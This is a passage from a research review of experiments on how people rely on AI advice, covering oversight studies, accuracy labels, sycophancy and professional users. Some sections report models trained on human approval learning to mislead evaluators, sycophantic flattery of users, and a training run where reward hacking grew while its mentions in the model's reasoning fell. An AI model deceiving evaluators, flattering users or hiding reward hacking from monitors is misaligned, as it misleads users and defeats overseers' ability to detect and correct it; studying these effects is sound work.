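More effort helps only if it uncovers mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, a study in scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Participants judged an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

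In the first study, 192 people made a guess, questioned a language model and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments brought no significant overall gain. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read both did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though each participant saw only one such question. An overseer is most useful on such questions, so the result deserves another test.

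The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the participant answered correctly afterwards. In 20, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together its replies to different questions, or did both. Looking for contradictions would be less useful with a model that made consistent mistakes.

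Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no difference in this study. This was a weak test of incentives, because the bonus depended on whether another AI became more accurate by imitating the participant's questions, and nobody earned it.

The second study gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw the AI's answer before they started. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which the AI had written to help them test its answer. The list did not improve accuracy. Freelancers who had it got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also got 73%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to be useful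 to a layperson.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group of freelancers, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Checking seems to have made errors look right, which can't happen in the model by Huang and colleagues, where a worker's check may at worst miss an error.

Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer who confirms one true statement in the AI's answer may become more confident in its conclusion, even though another part of the answer is wrong. The sources a layperson can find in 20 minutes may also point to the wrong answer on some of these questions. Under either explanation, paying people to spend longer on the same kind of research might only have made them more confident in wrong answers.

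### Rejecting good advice under observation

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested a motive that the acceptance rule leaves out. He asked 220 people to classify 50 blurred images. They chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and could then switch to it. Their initial answers were right only 47% of the time. They earned $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

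All participants had to join a video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average participant's rate. The review did not affect their pay.

When the AI disagreed with them, people who did not expect a review switched to its answer 79% of the time. People who expected one switched less often, by 6.9 percentage points, and their final accuracy was 78.2% rather than 80.9%. Almog estimates that these people rejected advice that was 85% accurate in favour of answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time.

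The 25% is a rough calculation that assumes the AI was as accurate on the rejected recommendations as on the whole set. The AI was probably less accurate when it disagreed with the participant, in which case the participants' own answers were less than 25% accurate.

Discomfort explains the effect of expecting a review on reliance better than effort or accuracy does. Participants had already put in the effort of choosing an answer, and Almog found no significant change in the accuracy of their first answers or the time they took. Among the 110 people who expected a review, 42 said that the coming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. In an exploratory analysis, participants from ethnic minorities accounted for most of the effect, though the groups were small.

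One could extend the acceptance rule so that the discomfort of being seen to follow an AI counts against accepting its advice. The rule would then fit the evidence, but it would no longer be a theory of effort and accuracy alone. It would also predict that showing managers how often staff follow the AI can increase underreliance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment on an online labour platform, supports this prediction. Workers used AI less and performed worse when their evaluators could see how much they relied on it. They feared that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

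### What paid online participants can show

People's reluctance to spend effort best explains the results of the maze experiments, where overreliance changed with both the difficulty of checking and the reward. It also explains the lower reliance under the bonus schemes and some of the response to money in the film questions. It doesn't explain why doing research strengthened people's belief in wrong answers, which has more to do with how they interpret evidence than with how much they gather. Explaining why people refused good advice when they were observed requires a social motive.

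Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, they can conclude that a bonus or an expected review changed behaviour. The size of the change is much harder to generalise to a workplace. In Almog's experiment, each correct answer was worth an average of 10 cents, since only one round in 50 counted towards pay. Rejecting a recommendation cost a participant about six cents on average, so a little embarrassment was enough to outweigh the loss. Most of the other experiments also paid pennies or cents per answer and lasted less than an hour, and none of the participants' mistakes harmed anyone else.

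Higher pay does not remove all of these limits. The freelancers who researched legal and medical questions earned $17.50 per question, but they had no client to lose, no colleague to explain themselves to and no professional training in the subject. Almog expects the fear of being judged to be stronger at work, where people know their observers and will meet them again. That is plausible, but a doctor or benefits clerk also has stronger reasons to get the answer right than a six-cent payment.

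## Laboratory experiments on what users know about an AI's quality

In one experiment, people who answered film questions with a language model's help greatly overrated the model. Other experimenters have varied how much participants know about an AI's accuracy.

### A market with bad systems in it

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small market in which some AI systems were "lemons", as in Akerlof's account of used cars. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, whether it came from the participant or the AI. Participants learned at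 once whether the answer was right. The pool of systems then changed, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers told participants only that this share stayed constant. Every system had an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% and a rating for the quality of its training data. Good systems scored high on both. Bad systems all had poor data, but a third had the 90% accuracy score, as a real product might if it did well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere.

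With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they could also see the accuracy scores. Full disclosure added the data ratings, which identified the good systems with certainty. For each pool, 50 people had no disclosure and another 50 had partial disclosure. A further 30 had full disclosure, but only for the pool with nine bad systems.

### What an accuracy label is worth

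Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would get about 55% of the answers right by themselves. Answering alone would then earn an average of 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 coins, compared with 27 for using a good system and 4.5 for using a bad one. In a pool with six bad systems, picking one at random would earn an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, three fewer than answering alone.

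Accuracy labels reverse this. All four good systems have the high score, and so do two of the six bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3.

Picking among the high scorers is therefore worth 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, three more than answering alone. The table shows the same calculation for the other pools.

| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
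|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a high-scoring system is good | 87.5% | 66.7% | 25% |
| Gain from delegating, no disclosure | +3.8 coins | −3.0 | −9.8 |
| Gain from delegating, partial disclosure | +7.7 coins | +3.0 | −6.4 |
| Gain from delegating, full disclosure | +10.5 coins | +10.5 | +10.5 |

(The researchers' own payoff table has slightly different figures for three and nine bad systems, such as +4.5 and −8.25 without disclosure. They do not follow exactly from the stated accuracies, but the signs are the same.)

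The value of a label depends on what a person would do without it. When three systems are bad, she should delegate even without the label, which adds about 3.9 coins by helping her choose a better system. When six are bad, the label adds 3 coins, because without it she should answer alone. When nine are bad, it adds nothing, because even a high-scoring system is right only 34% of the time and she should ignore them all.

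### Too little use and too much

Participants adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough. The delegation rates below combine the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups, which did not differ significantly.

| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without labels | Always delegate | Never | Never |
| Best policy with accuracy labels | Always delegate | Always | Never |
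| Decisions delegated | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra coins per ten decisions from accuracy labels | 36 | 24 | 8 (not significant) |
| Extra coins per ten decisions from full disclosure | Not tested | Not tested | 91 |

People without labels could have learned from feedback which kind of pool they faced, since one right answer in five delegated decisions is about eleven times as likely with nine bad systems as with three. Yet their estimates of the number of bad systems did not improve significantly. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine. Their delegation did change, however. The researchers estimate that someone who at first delegated half her decisions would, by the last round, have delegated about two-thirds with three bad systems and about 40% with nine. One obstacle to learning was that participants saw an AI's result only when they delegated,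 so those who kept answering alone learned nothing about the pool.

Slow updating is probably another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed by task. Participants' beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, so that for every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict, since a system's success at one task can be some evidence about another. But the carry-over could mislead a user whose AI is good at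 grammar and bad at travel planning.

Accuracy labels in the market experiment improved people's choice of system but did not make them delegate more. In all three pools, participants who saw the labels sent a smaller share of their delegated decisions to bad systems. With six bad systems, the labels should have moved people from never delegating to always delegating. But even at the upper end of the margin of error, someone who delegated half her decisions without labels would have delegated less than two-thirds with them. The estimate for three bad systems is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase.

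Erlei and colleagues overstate the effect of labels when they write that labels were strong enough to offset a doubling of bad systems. Without labels, going from three to six bad systems lowered earnings by 39 coins per ten decisions. Participants with six bad systems and labels still earned 14 coins less than those with three and no labels, so the labels made up almost two-thirds of the loss. The paper also reports that people with nine bad systems and labels picked bad ones 55 percentage points too often. This is impossible under the paper's own model, in which someone who picks only high scorers still gets a bad system 75% of the time, because 55 points more would exceed 100%. People may have used the labels better in that pool than the paper suggests, and their larger mistake was delegating at all.

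Under full disclosure, participants could see which system was 90% accurate, so they didn't have to work this out. When they delegated, they almost always chose that system, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected by always delegating.

### Telling people how often the AI is right

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave each participant a single AI adviser and varied its accuracy and whether participants knew how accurate it was. The 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI's guesses were real ones made by GPT-4,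 a language model, and the researchers chose transcripts on which it had been right in one, two or three cases out of five.

| AI's accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses switched, accuracy hidden | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Guesses switched, accuracy disclosed | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | −5 points | −2 (not significant) | +10 |
| Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed | 0 points | +2 (not significant) | +10 |

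People who did not know their AI adviser's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time and relied on it about equally, whichever of the three advisers they had. Disclosing the accuracy therefore changed little for the best adviser and reduced reliance on the other two. It also prevented the loss that the worst adviser caused when its accuracy was hidden.

But participants who were told the AI's accuracy still relied on it too much in some cases and too little in others. Random guessing is right a third of the time, so an AI with 20% accuracy is worse than guessing. Informed participants still adopted its answer in 14% of cases. Participants whose AI was right 60% of the time would have done best to follow it every time, but even when told its accuracy, they got only 46% of their answers right.

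The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy is sound because the transcripts were the same and participants were randomly assigned to see the accuracy figure or not. Comparisons among the three advisers are less reliable because each adviser had its own five transcripts, and participants working alone got only 28% right on the worst adviser's set, against 41% and 37% on the others. In smaller extra groups, asking participants to estimate the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses changed how often they switched when the adviser was poor.

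Warnings may affect people's reliance on an AI less when they don't include a number. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter its users. Some saw a label disclosing this tendency, and some saw one that also described its effects. Both labels made people think the AI was less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A person who learns that an adviser is right one time in five can compare this with her own chances of being right, but if she is only warned about flattery, she has to work out which advice it has affected.

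### Reputation in place of accuracy

People who aren't given an accuracy figure rely on what they already believe about the source. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to estimate how much of a news article had been written by a person rather than an AI. The students then saw an estimate by ChatGPT or another student and could revise their own. They did this for 30 articles without learning the right answers.

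The two kinds of advice were almost equally good. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "half" scores 0.603, ChatGPT's estimates averaged 0.721 and the students' 0.719. But the weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for fellow students. If a person and her adviser are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is near 0.5. The students therefore gave their peers' advice too little weight and ChatGPT's perhaps slightly too much.

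Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger improvement among those advised by ChatGPT to the quality of its advice. But average quality was so close that the difference in how much weight people gave the advice seems a better explanation. Good advice did help more when people gave it more weight.

Later sessions with 133 other students make the role of reputation clearer. These students gave a weight of 0.551 to linguistics experts, 0.505 to ChatGPT and 0.322 to students from earlier sessions. The experts' estimates were the least accurate of the three, at 0.692, though no payment depended on them. Across the experiment, participants gave more weight to advice from the kind of source, AI or human, that they believed was better at the task. In the first sessions, the researchers asked about this belief only after the 30 articles, so reliance might have shaped the answers. In the later sessions, they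 asked at the start and found a similar pattern. Students' reliance on advice did not change as the experiment went on, which is unsurprising because they never found out whether the advice was right.

### Why full information did not bring full use

Risk aversion does not explain why people with full disclosure kept 42% of decisions for themselves. Both options paid 30 coins or nothing, and delegating to a good system offered a 90% chance of winning, compared with about 55% for answering alone. Even a very risk-averse person should prefer the better chance of the same prize. Participants' stated willingness to take risks did not explain how much they delegated either. Some could still have doubted the 90% figure, but feedback on each delegated decision should have eased that doubt.

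Overconfidence explains more, though it would have to be very strong. In the lie-detection experiment, participants estimated their chance of being right at about 60%, when it was really 35%. That could explain why they did not always follow an AI with 60% accuracy, since they thought they were just as accurate, but not why they would reject one with 90% accuracy.

Participants in the market might have kept only the decisions they were more than 90% sure of. If so, they were overconfident, because the loss of 147 coins over the roughly 13 decisions that the average person kept implies that they got only about half of those right. Erlei and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of each answer, so they cannot tell whether this happened. Overconfidence did reduce delegation in a study by Dargnies and colleagues, described in *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of economic experiments.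 Managers delegated too few hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overrated their own ability, and feedback on their own errors made them delegate more.

Limited attention could also be responsible, because finding a good system took effort. People understood the labels, since they almost never delegated to a bad system. But the scores appeared only when a participant moved the cursor over a system, and the order changed every round. With one good system among ten, a participant would have had to inspect five or six on average to find it, for a gain of 10.5 coins, or about 3.5 pence. That effort may have pushed people away from the AI, whereas in the acceptance rule effort pushes them towards it. If so, people should delegate more when most systems in the pool are good, but the researchers tested full disclosure only where good systems were hardest to find.

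People may also want to decide for themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, reports two paid laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting. According to Irlenbusch's summary, participants made too little use of both human agents and AI, even when the agents were demonstrably better. This suggests they were reluctant to give up control rather than averse to machines. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, but they still used it too little.

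The market experiment cannot separate these motives, but small changes to it could. Putting the good system at the top of the list would remove the need to search for it. Telling participants their own score so far would correct overconfidence, and offering a human expert who is right 90% of the time would show whether the reluctance is specific to AI. The 58% is a rough estimate because only 30 people had full disclosure.

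### One number for one system

The bad systems in the market were unusual because they were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions. That made them very informative, since doing the opposite of what they recommended would be right 85% of the time. If they had been right 70% of the time, which is closer to a mediocre real tool, delegating would have beaten a person with 55% accuracy in every pool. The finding that people delegate too much when bad systems are common therefore depends on how bad these systems were. Real differences in quality are usually smaller, which makes a wrong choice less harmful but also harder to notice.

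The market also had fixed prices, and sellers could not build reputations. Even if prices could change, they might not reveal much about quality. Schleef (2026) found that people would pay for an algorithm that ranked options by their own risk preferences, but that the amount hardly depended on how much they stood to gain. If buyers of AI tools behave the same way, a developer who makes a tool more useful may not be able to charge much more for it, even when buyers can see the improvement.

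The benefits clerk's AI, unlike the systems in the market, is more accurate on some kinds of file than on others. In the earlier example, it was right on 80 of 100 claims, but on only 4 of the 12 back-payment claims where it disagreed with her. A label reading "80% accurate" would be true, but it would encourage her to follow the AI when they disagree about back payments, which she should not do. She needs a separate figure for back payments, which the developer may never have calculated.

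## How a model's wording and reports affect what people can judge

Without an accuracy figure for back payments, the clerk has only the draft to go on. Even if she has no time to check the income calculation, she can see within seconds how well the draft reads, how long it is, whether it cites regulations, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with what she already thought. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

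### When good writing stops being a clue

Good writing is some evidence of a good answer when the writer is a person, because someone who writes a long, well-organised explanation has usually had to learn something about the subject. But a language model can write equally well when it is wrong.

Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and 90% of the correct drafts read well but only 30% of the wrong ones do. The clerk checks only the 22 drafts that read badly and finds every error in them, so she catches 14 of the 20. Then the developer trains the model to write better, and 95% of both correct and wrong drafts read well. The clerk now checks five drafts and catches one error. The model is as accurate as before, but her catch rate has dropped from 70% to 5%. Unless she knows about the training, she will also still believe that a well-written draft has a 92% chance of being right,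 when the chance is now 80%.

Citations are different because a reader can open the sources and check them. In the 2025 question-answering experiment described earlier, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it gave sources. Citations don't protect a reader who sees them in a draft but opens none.

### Confidence inside the model and on the page

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option, and researchers use the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with how likely people thought an answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

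Such estimates can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. That overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the wide range of confidence should also have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, and participants still did only slightly better than guessing.

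The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty, in about nine words. On the measure above, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, so the extra reading took up their attention and made them more confident without helping them judge.

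Since wording changes people's confidence, a developer could use it to convey how reliable each answer is. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning of doubt is more useful to someone who can find the answer another way, such as a clerk who can check a bank statement.

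The warning also has to be based on sound estimates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that the models, like people, were overconfident on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave more nuanced estimates.

### Training on approval

Developers have traditionally used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape how models answer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. If the people comparing answers are in a hurry and judge by fluency or length, training can make answers more fluent or longer without making them any better.

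Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval, an imperfect stand-in for correctness, taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In their experiments, people had limited time to evaluate a model's answers and computer programs.

The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when its answer was right or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, training did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The models are old by now, but the experiment shows that rewarding accuracy alone can make a model more accurate while leaving people reluctant to rely on it.

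Mitchell and colleagues warn that oversight itself may contribute to this process. Developers can train models on overseers' decisions, so if the clerk approves forty drafts without reading them, a later model may learn from her approvals.

### Flattery that users rate highly

Agreement is another sign of quality that is easy for users to notice, and they find it pleasant. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. That figure overstates the difference between models and ordinary readers, some of whom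 would also have disagreed with the forum.

The researchers then ran two experiments to see how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the human verdict against them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic model compared with the non-sycophantic one. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

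| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They were less willing to make amends, possibly because the model's responses mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

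Both experiments compared a flattering model with a frank one, so they cannot show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or frankness made them less sure. The researchers measured people's intentions to apologise or change, but did not check who later apologised. People's judgment clearly changed, but only the first experiment had a verdict on who was in the wrong to compare it with.

Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market want good cars but cannot identify them. Sycophancy adds a different problem, because people preferred the model that flattered them. A developer who offers a franker model could lose users even if everyone could tell the two apart. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to curb sycophancy. A third-party label may not help much, since warnings about flattery barely reduced its influence in the experiment described earlier.

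Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns outside the laboratory. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from mid-December 2025. They mostly measured potential harm, meaning whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs or whether the user was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI.

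Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, where it was below 1%. The most common cause of potentially false beliefs was flattering confirmation of something the user already thought. The second most common was false precision, meaning specific claims about things nobody could know. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them almost unchanged.

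Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the second group who had sent AI-written messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

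In the researchers' separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Most of the flagged conversations showed only a potential for harm, so the ratings don't fully support Mitchell and colleagues' description of the study as showing that users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality while they rated the conversations favourably. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. Still, people usually rate advice before they know how it turns out, so a high rating is weak evidence that the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes favoured those with more potential for harm, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

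The classifications are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how serious each case was, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level difference can decide whether a conversation counts as moderate or mild.

### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

An overseer who distrusts a model's polished answer may read the reasoning the model wrote before it. That reasoning can reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. But the reasoning becomes less informative if training also rewards or penalizes what the model writes there.

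Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing training run, according to its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

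Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that a 26% increase in the signs of hacking means 26% more hacks. It would then have hacked 126 tasks at the end. The number of hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted hacking terms would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. She would have to examine the solutions to discover that it had grown, and reading the reasoning was supposed to save her that work.

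In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when someone instructs them to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

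### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, two of which concern what users can judge. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is honesty and transparency, which requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. The other is facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

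The new Spec also addresses the conflict between pleasing users and serving them. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what a person really wants. In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send it. Such a warning would have been useful to some of the people in the Claude conversations who regretted their AI-written messages. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

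Some of these norms are easier to override than others. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier version of the spec, lists the rules against lying and sycophancy at "user level" and the rule about expressing uncertainty at the lower "guideline" level. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override user-level rules, while context alone can override a guideline. Under that ranking, if a benefits office's decision template left no room for doubt, the model might have written drafts that expressed no doubt.

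In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to convey no more or less confidence than it has, to avoid even white lies, and not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. The main difference is in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An outsider can more easily test whether a model followed a specific rule than whether it has a good character, though a rule may not fit a case its writers did not foresee.

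There is much less evidence on whether models comply. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place before Anthropic published this constitution, and they did not test compliance with it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests against an earlier version of the Spec, published on its alignment blog, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance and did better on honesty than older models, partly because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. A model that follows almost every rule but seldom admits doubt could still score 85 overall.

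## Field studies of recruiters, doctors, judges and umpires

Most people in the experiments so far had no training in the task and lost a few cents when they got it wrong. Professionals have experience, a reputation and often facts that no AI system has, and these are the usual reasons for leaving a person in charge. It is hard to establish whether they use these advantages well, because researchers have to know what the right decision would have been. Researchers can determine this for recruiters, radiologists and tennis umpires, but it is much harder for judges. These studies used technology from before 2025 and no language models, so the results are evidence about professionals rather than about today's AI.

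### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform to assess 44 job applications each. They earned about $40 an hour on average and up to $20 more for accuracy. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could check each decision against the applicant's test score.

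One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told each of these groups how accurate its AI was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover the remaining 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures in the table adjust for differences between the groups.

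| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score on a ten-point accuracy scale | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were less accurate than those with the 75%-accurate AI, but the evidence is thin. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the ten-point scale, which also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, but its statistical significance is still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

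The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than everyone else, which fits the models in which people check less as an AI improves. But the gap arose because the 75% AI made recruiters work more than those with no AI, not because the 85% AI made them work less. Recruiters with the 75% AI did not click on significantly more parts of the application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

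Recruiters in both groups lost accuracy because they overruled good advice, although the paper's title suggests that they stopped paying attention and let the AI decide. Accepting every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI would have made recruiters right eleven percentage points more often than they were. With the near-perfect AI, accepting every recommendation would have produced almost no errors, but recruiters still got about 15% of decisions wrong.

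The experiment is better known in a more dramatic version. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's estimates do not support the comparison with no AI, since recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those who worked alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

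The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points among experienced recruiters and by 17 among less experienced ones, which suggests that experience made people more willing to trust their own judgment even when they should not have. But experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. The groups were small, and the difference between 11 and 17 points could be chance.

The reported rates at which recruiters followed the AI also call for some caution: 85% for the near-perfect AI, 74% for the 85%-accurate AI and 53% for the 75%-accurate AI. A recruiter who ignored the 75%-accurate AI, and was right as often as the group without AI, would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time if the recruiter's errors were unrelated to the AI's. The reported 53% is lower, so either recruiters deliberately disagreed with the weaker AI or the measure missed some of their agreement.

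### Radiologists who counted the X-ray twice

A shadow on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. A radiologist usually has the patient's history, while an AI trained on images does not, so the two together should do better than either alone.

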